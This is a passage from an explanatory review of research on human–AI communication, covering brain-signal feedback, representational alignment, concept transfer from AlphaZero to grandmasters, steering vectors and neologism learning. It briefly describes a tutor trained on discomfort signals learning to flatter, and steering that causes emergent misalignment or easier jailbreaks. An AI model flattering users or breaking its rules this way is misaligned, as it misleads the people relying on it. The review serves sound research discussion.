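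Long also suggested using brain data as a richer approval signal. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose verdict is used to train them. A recording of the judge's brain activity could provide more information than the verdict alone. The experiments with robots and images are simple versions of this idea. Finally, Long proposed using brain data in value learning more generally, to help rule out some of the many sets of preferences that fit a person's behaviour. He admitted that he could say little about how this would work without a better account of how the brain represents value.

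*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) develops similar ideas in more anatomical detail and proposes training models with both rewards and examples of reasoning taken from brain scans. Donoso argues that actions reveal only part of what the brain is doing, so scans may contain information that ratings and text leave out. This is plausible, but much of the extra information may be unrelated to what the person wants. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

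### What does a reading mean?

Interpreting a brain recording requires establishing which patterns go with which reactions, such as approval. This is the grounding problem, and Long saw that it could be hard. Donoso acknowledges a version of it, noting that activity in a brain region doesn't straightforwardly reveal a particular mental process because the same region can take part in several.

The usual solution is to train a decoder on labelled examples, but what it learns depends on how the examples were labelled. Zhang and colleagues used the participants' own button presses as labels and discarded trials in which people changed their minds, so a perfect decoder would reproduce the button presses. Santaniello and colleagues labelled each robot action by comparing it with what a near-optimal program would have done. They acknowledge that participants may have judged the actions differently,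 and a decoder that predicted these labels perfectly would only reproduce information the experimenters already had.

A decoder could still be useful after training by supplying feedback when nobody has time to give a rating. It might also help people who can't press a button. Zhang and colleagues hope to serve this group, but all ten of their participants were healthy.

For everyone else, a finer rating scale is a serious alternative to decoding brain signals, as Long recognised. By Wolpaw's formula, a yes-or-no decoder with 80.7 per cent accuracy conveys about 0.29 bits per image. A reliable button conveys 1 bit, and a ten-point scale could convey up to 3.3 bits if people used every point equally often and consistently. Real ratings convey less than that, but they would have to convey far less to be worse than the decoder. Santaniello and colleagues also cite evidence that agents learn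 better from wider scales.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, suggested that a brain interface might measure many reactions at once, which a single scale could not. A joke might score high on funniness, middling on embarrassment and low on disgust. People would struggle to rate fifteen such qualities at the same time. Byrnes offered no opinion on whether this would help with alignment, and noted that several of the relevant structures are deep in the brain. Functional MRI can reach them, but the person has to lie still in a scanner.

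*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) is a modest step in this direction. It examines whether EEG classifiers for workload and agreement, developed in controlled tasks, carry over to conversation with an AI system. Decoding fifteen qualities is a long way off, since the blood-flow decoders had trouble separating even three levels of one quality, and each new scale would need its own grounding. If people have to report their embarrassment to calibrate an embarrassment scale, any mistakes they make about it will end up in the scale.

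### Feelings and values

Even a perfectly decoded reaction might be a poor guide to what someone values. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as an advantage that error-related potentials are involuntary, because people can give feedback without interrupting the task. Donoso adds that automatic signals have a degree of objectivity that ratings lack. They are also harder to fake. But the reward-rational model treats behaviour as a choice, and nobody chooses an error-related potential. A robot can still use the reaction as evidence, but it needs a different model of what causes the reaction.

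Surprise is one likely cause. The people in Kim's dataset were reacting to robot actions that violated their expectations, which is not quite the same as actions they disapproved of. If the arm made an unexpected detour around the laptop, its user might register an error and then be glad of the detour a second later. *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* (Kang, Khorasani and colleagues, 2023) proposes interpreting brain signals using a computational model of the user's thinking. An accurate model of what the user expected might help to separate surprise from disapproval.

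Other reactions conflict with values that the person holds firmly. A student who asks for honest criticism may feel awful reading it and still want it. An AI tutor trained to avoid causing that feeling would learn to flatter. But a parent who flinches as a robot swings a pan past a child has revealed something important that they may never have thought to put in an instruction. A decoder might classify both reactions as equally negative, but only the student would object if the system changed its behaviour to prevent them.

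The system could treat a strong reaction as a reason to pause and ask the person about it, and give their considered answer more weight than the reaction itself. If the decoder was wrong, the system would only have asked an unnecessary question.

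## When a person and a model represent things alike

A robot can learn from a push that its user wants to protect the laptop only if it already distinguishes the laptop from the rest of the desk. Most wordless signals have this limitation. The receiver of a push, a frown or a sample picture must work out which features of the situation matter, and will probably get this wrong if it groups things differently from the sender. People misunderstand each other for this reason too. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys research in which differences in what people meant by a word predicted failures of communication. It also describes brain scans in which a listener's activity matched the speaker's only when the listener understood.

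Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. Their activity doesn't have to be identical. The neurons in a brain don't come paired with the numbers in a model, so researchers can't compare them one by one. Instead, they either compare the pattern of similarities inside each system or look for a mapping, a rule that converts one system's states into the other's.

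### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis compares the patterns of similarity. It works like this:

1. Show both systems the same items, such as 100 photographs, and record the activity that each item produces.
2. Within each system, measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of items. A common measure is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns. The distance is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated.
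3. List each system's distances, with the pairs in the same order. A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs.
4. Rank the distances in each list and correlate the ranks. The result is 1 if the systems put the pairs in the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Because the comparison uses only the distances, the recordings can come from different kinds of instruments. An early study compared electrode recordings from a monkey's visual cortex with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures and found similar patterns.

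Suppose a person and a model give these distances for three animals:

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and tiger | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and tiger | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are already ranks, and they differ by −2, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 6. For n pairs, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. The person puts the cat with the dog, perhaps because both are pets, while the model puts it with the tiger, perhaps because both are felines. Both could name all three animals correctly. But if the person showed the model a cat to get pictures of similar animals, the model would return the tiger first. (Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since two random orders would score 0.5 or more half the time.)

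Researchers find a mapping by fitting a rule on some items and testing it on others. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it works well only if the two systems already arrange the items in much the same way. A more flexible linear mapping can stretch some dimensions and shrink others. In the example, stretching a dimension for tameness might bring the model's cat closer to the dog. Success with a flexible mapping therefore shows that the model contains the right information, but not that it gives that information the same weight as a person does.

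### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world.

Their mathematical argument starts from an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Things that occur together in the pictures then occur together equally often in the text. Some training methods place items according to how often they occur together:

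similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

P(a) is the overall probability of encountering a, and P(a | b) is the probability of encountering it near b. If forks are eight times more common near knives than in general, their similarity is log₂ 8, or 3. That figure would be the same for pictures and text, so a model trained on either would end up with the same arrangement. Colours come close to this ideal, since models trained only on text arrange them roughly as people perceive them.

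Most content fits the ideal less well. Huh and colleagues concede that language may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues first tested their hypothesis on 78 vision models and found that those which did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model matched the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. They left open whether this score shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

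Later tests have weakened the case. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Many measures rise when a model uses longer lists of numbers, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 30-layer models means picking the highest of 900 scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that one model's representation of a cat might be paired with the other's representation of a teapot, and measuring the scores that resulted. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

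Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly crude. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with more items to choose from. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car only because nothing closer is available. In a huge one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

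A harder test would lower almost any score, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. So the models share broad categories and differ on the details. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that the remaining gap isn't just due to a lack of description. Across 55 language models, the newer ones that did better on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely, although the original trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

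### Brains and language models

Two models can agree with each other and still differ from people, so the comparison with brains matters more here. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers, who each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. The team also ran the text through three language models, each trained on only one of the languages.

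The researchers first compared the models with each other by fitting a rotation on half of the story's roughly 1,650 sentences and testing it on the rest. The correlation, measured relative to untrained models, was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. These matches are weak, but the models had no language in common and nobody had trained them to agree.

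Zada and colleagues fitted a mapping from the English model's numbers to an English speaker's brain activity, then tested it on a part of the story left out of the fitting. Its predictions also matched the brain activity of Chinese and French speakers hearing the same sentences in their own languages, though slightly less well, particularly in areas that process speech sounds. We would expect this if the mapping had captured something about the story's meaning.

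This is good evidence that brains and language models carry some of the same information, but weaker evidence that they arrange it alike, because the mapping could give extra weight to whichever numbers best predicted the brain. Zada and colleagues also tested the predictions against the average activity of a group. A listener who is terrified of snakes may respond unusually to the snake in the story, and averaging hides this. Someone trying to communicate with a model needs it to match them individually, even where they differ from the average listener.

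### Training models to match people

If models don't group things as people do, training can bring their groupings closer to ours. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which people and models pick the odd one out of three pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

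Researchers already had millions of human answers to such questions, but these covered only a few thousand images, and models trained directly on the answers lost other skills. The team therefore used the answers to train a small add-on to a large vision model, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. The resulting "teacher" model then produced millions of human-like answers about a million other images, and the team trained several more models on those answers.

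On comparisons between broadly different things, the original models agreed with people 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33. After training, they agreed 66 to 69 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 62 per cent. The models could exceed the human figure because the correct answer was whatever most people chose, and individuals often disagree with the majority. On finer distinctions within a category, the trained models reached 59 to 63 per cent, slightly below the human figure of 66.

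The training also made the models more useful. Before it, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals, which helps when a model has to learn the category "animal" from a single picture of a lizard. In tests of learning categories from one example each, scores improved in 32 of 40 cases. A human-like arrangement may not be the only good one, though. The earlier survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes a study in which models very unlike people also learned well from a few examples, while models moderately similar to people did worst.

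Models can also be trained on brain recordings. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that speech models trained on several people's brain responses matched new people's brain responses better and improved on tests of meaning. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to be worse at predicting brain activity, and the models' linguistic ability declined. Training models to predict brain activity better improved syntax and semantics overall, but only two of the gains on individual linguistic phenomena were statistically significant. Nearly all of this research concerns vision and language. Zhong and Obrist (2025), in *Envision Human-AI Perceptual Alignment from a Multimodal Interaction Perspective*, call for similar attention to touch and smell.

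### Chess concepts that fade

A model's early layers can represent something close to human concepts that its later layers lose. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They chose six concepts that chess players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares deep in enemy territory). They trained probes, simple programs that predict from a layer's activity whether a position contains a concept. Half the positions did, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

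In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50 to 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network drifts towards "alien" representations as it gets closer to choosing a move.

Another possible explanation is that the late layers drop information about the position once it is no longer needed. The early scores are also ambiguous, because layers close to the input still contain a nearly complete description of the board, and the probe might be computing the concept from that description. Training the same probe directly on the board would help show whether it is.

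The researchers also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. The probes, which were trained on ordinary chess, did worse on these positions. For the most accurate type, the drop ranged from 4 percentage points for control of the centre to 11 for knight outposts. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, which is larger than most of the drops in its results. The network plays Chess960 much closer to amateur level, which may explain some of the drop. Someone who relied on the probes to follow the network's play would still have found them less reliable in unfamiliar positions.

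### Why a high score isn't enough

Two systems can get a high similarity score while responding to different things. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, since cat-shaped things usually have fur. A person who recognises cats by shape and a model that recognises them by texture will agree about nearly every photograph, but they will disagree about a cat-shaped cushion in zebra print. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to an old puzzle in philosophy called the disjunction problem. An internal state that usually occurs with cats but sometimes with small foxes at dusk could stand for "cat" and occasionally be wrong, or it could stand for "cat or small fox at dusk" and never be wrong. Correlations can't settle which is right, because both readings fit the same data.

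A person and a model can get a perfect score even when their values are opposite, because the analysis compares distances and ignores direction. Suppose a person rates three outcomes 0, 1 and 3, and a model rates them 3, 2 and 0. For both, the distance is 1 between the first and second outcomes, 2 between the second and third, and 3 between the first and third. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, yet the person's highest-rated outcome is the model's lowest-rated.

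Shared representations can still help with value learning, because a robot that doesn't represent a laptop can't learn that anyone cares about it. But a good understanding of what people want can also be used to exploit them, as con artists do.

The score is also an average over pairs of items, so it can hide a large disagreement about a single item. With 100 items, each item appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent. If a model matched a person perfectly on everything else and placed that one item at random, the score would still be about 0.98. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier evidence of convergence came from groups of items, and shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by choosing which items to include.

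Suppose the misplaced item is a death cap that the model has grouped with edible mushrooms. The model and its user may both represent mushrooms as more like moss than like motorbikes, and the evidence for convergence mostly supports this kind of broad agreement. But someone picking mushrooms to eat needs to distinguish edible species from poisonous ones. Pairs of edible mushrooms and their poisonous lookalikes would test the model far better than another thousand photographs of assorted objects.

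## Passing concepts between models and people

A person and a model that group things differently may each have concepts that the other lacks. Been Kim, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with two overlapping circles, one for human knowledge (H) and one for machine knowledge (M). H − M is the knowledge only humans have, and M − H is the knowledge only machines have. In a 2022 ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, Kim argued for developing a language that would let people learn from AI, and accepted that it would be imperfect, like every other language.

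Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly looked for concepts that models and people share. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without seeing any human games. The usual example of M − H, the concepts that models have and people lack, is move 37 in a game of Go that DeepMind's AlphaGo won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

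The circles make the boundary look neater than it probably is. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect many concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. For instance, a network may track whether a film review is positive but treat sarcasm quite differently from a human reader.

### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts in M − H and teach them to people. Researchers usually find a concept vector by collecting examples of the concept, but they can't do that if nobody knows what the concept is. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. If there is a reason for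 the preference, something in the network's activity should differ between the preferred line of play and the rejected one. The researchers looked for the simplest vector that captured the difference:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same depth in the rejected line. The dot product v·z, found by multiplying matching numbers in v and z and adding the results, measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes v sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are zero. In practice v·z⁺ₜ has to exceed v·z⁻ₜ by some margin, since a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that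 is only better than nearby solutions.

Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, and subtracting the rejected line's activity from the preferred line's gave (1, 2, −3) in one comparison and (−1, 2, 1) in another. Only the second number is higher on the preferred line both times, so the simplest vector uses that number and ignores the other two. In the real network, each layer the team searched had 16,384 numbers. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

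They searched positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did. In one such layer, the activity spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. These were late layers, and Lomasov and colleagues had trouble detecting human concepts in the late layers of a different chess network.

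Most of the vectors were useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They first checked whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to match the final version's choices on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved more on the test positions than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on the random positions, so some of the benefit probably wasn't specific to the concept. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

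The second filter selected for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human patterns did, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A vector that passes is harder to find in human games, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them, but it may still represent an idea that grandmasters know and seldom get to play.

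### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated their concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, and never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

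| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, but on very few puzzles. Schut and colleagues say that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48, a total that appears to include the teaching round, which reused the puzzles from the first. Each percentage therefore comes from only 12 to 16 answers, and one more success adds 6 to 8 points. The last figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the published table gives 7 of 15 but a gain of 6 points, which fits 7 of 16 better, and an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave 44 per cent.

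Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because by the usual formula, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.3, but by a much smaller margin.

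The last round used new puzzles, so nobody could score by remembering a solution. But the new puzzles may have happened to be easier, and random assignment gives only weak protection against that with four puzzles per concept in each round.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen solutions that looked wrong at first, a player might learn only to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they always look for unobvious ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The AI students had roughly this kind of comparison, but the grandmasters needed it more, because people can guess what researchers are looking for. The researchers fairly describe their result as a proof of concept.

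One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to the square e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and the sacrifice works only because of that weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

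Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it passed from a model to a person without anyone putting it into words. But AlphaZero and the grandmasters already had the board, rules and move notation of chess in common. Learning the concept would also have taken expertise, because a beginner would have seen only that a bishop took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one.

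### Adding a concept to a model

Steering goes in the opposite direction, from people to models. In its simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of a concept vector to the model's activity at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, v is the concept vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common method of finding v from pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and one not. Researchers average the activity for each group, then subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it. If the average is (4, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for neutral ones, then v is (3, 0). With α = 0.5, an activity of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5). The model's weights, which are its permanent settings, stay the same.

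The method assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in the model's activity, whatever the context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* considers several ways this assumption can fail. The direction may change with the context, the concept may not lie along a straight line, or the vector may mix several concepts. For example, if the flattering replies were also longer than the neutral ones, the vector would probably make the model's replies both more flattering and longer.

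Steering is not very reliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector may work on some inputs but have little effect, or the opposite effect, on others. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), how well steering works varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer, and it can work less well when the inputs differ from those used to find the vector. That paper tests whether researchers can predict a vector's performance from how cleanly the two groups of examples separate. Such a prediction would help a developer choose between vectors, but a user of the finished product would still need to know whether the vector was working on their particular question.

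Steering can also have side effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* finds that steering can cause the problem named in its title, in which a narrow change to a model leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites work in which harmless-looking steering made models easier to jailbreak (trick into breaking their own rules). *SteerCheck* (2026) is about auditing steering for such side effects. Steering may still be very useful to a researcher who can test a vector on thousands of inputs, but it is risky for an ordinary user, who would see the reply they asked for and have no reason to suspect that anything else had changed.

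### Giving users the controls

In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) propose that ordinary users should be able to work directly with a model's internal representations instead of only writing prompts and reading replies. They describe three kinds of interaction: inspecting a representation, steering it by degrees, and making a specific edit.

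Some tools already pass concepts between models and people. TalkTuner shows users what a chatbot's internal activity implies about their demographic characteristics and lets them change it. Neural Transparency displays a chart of the personality traits a custom chatbot is likely to show. But of the 11 existing interfaces Huang and colleagues list, only three are for non-experts.

Their own designs are speculative and untested on users. In one, an assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and short walks, and the user asks why. The interface traces the pattern to an internal feature that seems to represent a chronic health condition, which the model inferred from a symptom the user once mentioned. The user suppresses the feature and compares the assistant's suggestions with and without it. A model may represent a fact without using it, so if the recipes stay the same, something else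 was responsible for them.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from the inspection, because the user couldn't correct an assumption they didn't know the model had made. Asking the model might not have revealed it, since a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. Once the user knows about the mistake, they can just type "I don't have a heart condition".

Direct control seems more useful for things that come in degrees, such as how formal a letter should sound. Moving a slider a little is easier than finding words for "slightly more formal than that, but less than the first version". However, Huang and colleagues note that steering vectors generalise inconsistently and have unintended side effects, so a smooth slider could give a false impression of precision. Someone also has to label the slider by deciding that a direction in the model's activity means "formal", and users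 will assume that the model's concept matches theirs.

### Inventing new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose neologisms, new words for concepts that people want to teach machines or learn from them. They think people misunderstand models partly because they use familiar labels. If researchers find something in a network that responds to happy and unhappy text and call it "sentiment", they are likely to assume it works like human sentiment. A new name would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

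People invent words for similar reasons. "Doomscrolling" caught on because a short name for a common habit was useful. Successful words also have a convenient level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while a word like "thing" applies to almost everything, so it conveys very little.

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and all its later calculations start from these lists. Teaching it a new word works like this:

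1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding copied from an unrelated word or set at random.
2. Collect requests that contain the new word, such as "Give me a ~short answer". Pair each with a reply that shows the intended meaning and one that doesn't.
3. Freeze the rest of the model. Adjust only the new embedding, in small steps, until the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of reply and less likely to give the second.

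Training finds the embedding E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r), where x is the request, y_c the chosen reply and y_r the rejected reply. The loss L is high when the model favours the rejected reply. If nobody uses the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma, a small Google model. In one test, Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance of finding the right number within 10 tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even with 100 tries. A new word trained to mean "different from the previous answer" made the guesses much more varied. Another new word was meant to capture what Gemma would rate as a good answer. Gemma rated answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the request included "extremely" and the new word, and 3.2 when it also included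 "not". The difference is small, although Gemma tended to rate everything a 4.

In later, larger experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They scored each word by how far it moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0 per cent) to the behaviour in the training examples (100 per cent). The average was 92 per cent. The word for long answers scored only 36 per cent, while most of the others scored close to 100.

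The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. For the wrong-answer word, it described replies with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, the researchers substituted them for the new words and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. Descriptions compiled from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions scored 83 per cent on average, nearly as high as the words themselves.

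This test shows that a description produces the right behaviour, but not that it is an accurate definition. The full description of the wrong-answer word included a suggestion to reply with a random string of characters. It scored 127 per cent, meaning it made answers even more wrong than the training examples. Random characters are a wrong answer to almost any question, whatever the new word means to the model.

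When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that meant "single-sentence", its list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes these models answer briefly but doesn't suggest brevity to people. Even an ordinary English word can therefore work differently for models and people, and someone who used "lack" innocently might get a short reply without knowing why.

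### Would an ordinary instruction do?

An obvious alternative to teaching a model a new word is to tell it what you want. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, made this comparison with a model called Mistral 7B, using the same 0-to-100 scale:

| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
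| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The ordinary instruction worked about as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for children's answers. The new words also interfered with each other, which is a problem because combining words is supposed to be one of the method's advantages. Park and colleagues found that adding "not" or "anti-" to the children's word had a sensible effect, making the answers progressively more technical. The model occasionally coined words, such as "poornessily", in its explanations of the concept.

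This comparison favoured the ordinary instruction, because that instruction had generated the training examples and English can already express a request for a short answer. A fairer test uses a concept that is hard to describe, and Hewitt and colleagues included one: replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual reply. A new word for this concept succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt included five examples instead. The team trained it together with words for "short" and "containing numbers". For requests that combined all three, the new words scored 0.48 out of 1 and the examples 0.39. But the examples did better for short answers alone, and slightly better for short answers that contained numbers. New words seem most useful when people can recognise or measure what they want but can't easily explain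 it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply to four objections in their original paper, including the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve, so the problem will solve itself. They answer that a system that surpasses people will have more concepts that people lack. Their reply is plausible, and the evidence that models converge is much better for broad categories than for details. But a system that knows more than people isn't necessarily harder to understand, since good teachers can explain things to students who know far less than they do.

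Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always make up for a missing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, but argue that the description would often be too cumbersome to use, like having to define a house every time you mentioned one. That is a good argument for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, since something tedious to express can still be understood. The high scores for Gemma's descriptions also suggest that existing words can be enough for understanding.

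The remaining objectors would rather map a network's mechanisms in full, or describe them without simplification. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that scientists have mapped every connection in a tiny worm's nervous system and still don't properly understand the worm. They add that nobody would try to explain a model atom by atom, so every useful explanation leaves something out. This is a convincing defence of simplification, but it doesn't show that words are the best way to simplify, since a concept vector or a set of chess puzzles also leaves out most of the detail.

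### An addition to language or a replacement?

A new embedding and a steering vector are both lists of numbers that researchers derive from examples, and both change what a model does without changing its existing weights. The main difference is that a steering vector goes into the activity partway through the model, while an embedding takes the place of a word in a sentence. The person using an embedding is therefore still communicating through language, and can write "a ~short answer, unless the question is about medication". A steering vector on its own can't include a condition like this, so it pushes in the same direction whether the user asks about a film or an overdose, until someone changes the setting or writes a program to do so.

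Neologisms extend language, even though their meanings come from examples instead of definitions. Children learn many of their first words in a similar way. But a word is useful partly because other people know it, and at first only one model can use a new embedding. Another model would need its own training, and a colleague would have to study the examples or rely on a description.

The AlphaZero study taught its concepts without language, but they could still be given names. Chess players already have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns they learn from examples, and these words let them discuss a position without setting up a board. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. A name would make it easier for a grandmaster to mention the idea to a colleague, who would probably still need to see the puzzles to understand it.

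## Reading meaning from the brain

A grandmaster who has learned an idea from AlphaZero has to play a move or use words to show it. A read channel could in principle pick up the idea from the brain instead. Some decoders already turn brain activity into text very accurately, but they recover words the person was trying to say. There is much less evidence that a decoder can recover a meaning the person hasn't put into words.

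### From electrodes to text

Speech implants typically work in four steps:

1. Record the activity. Tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and jaw measure voltages, typically 30,000 times a second.
2. Extract features. Software divides the recording into slices of 10 or 20 thousandths of a second. In each slice it counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, which is a sign that nearby neurons are firing, and measures the strength of the signal.
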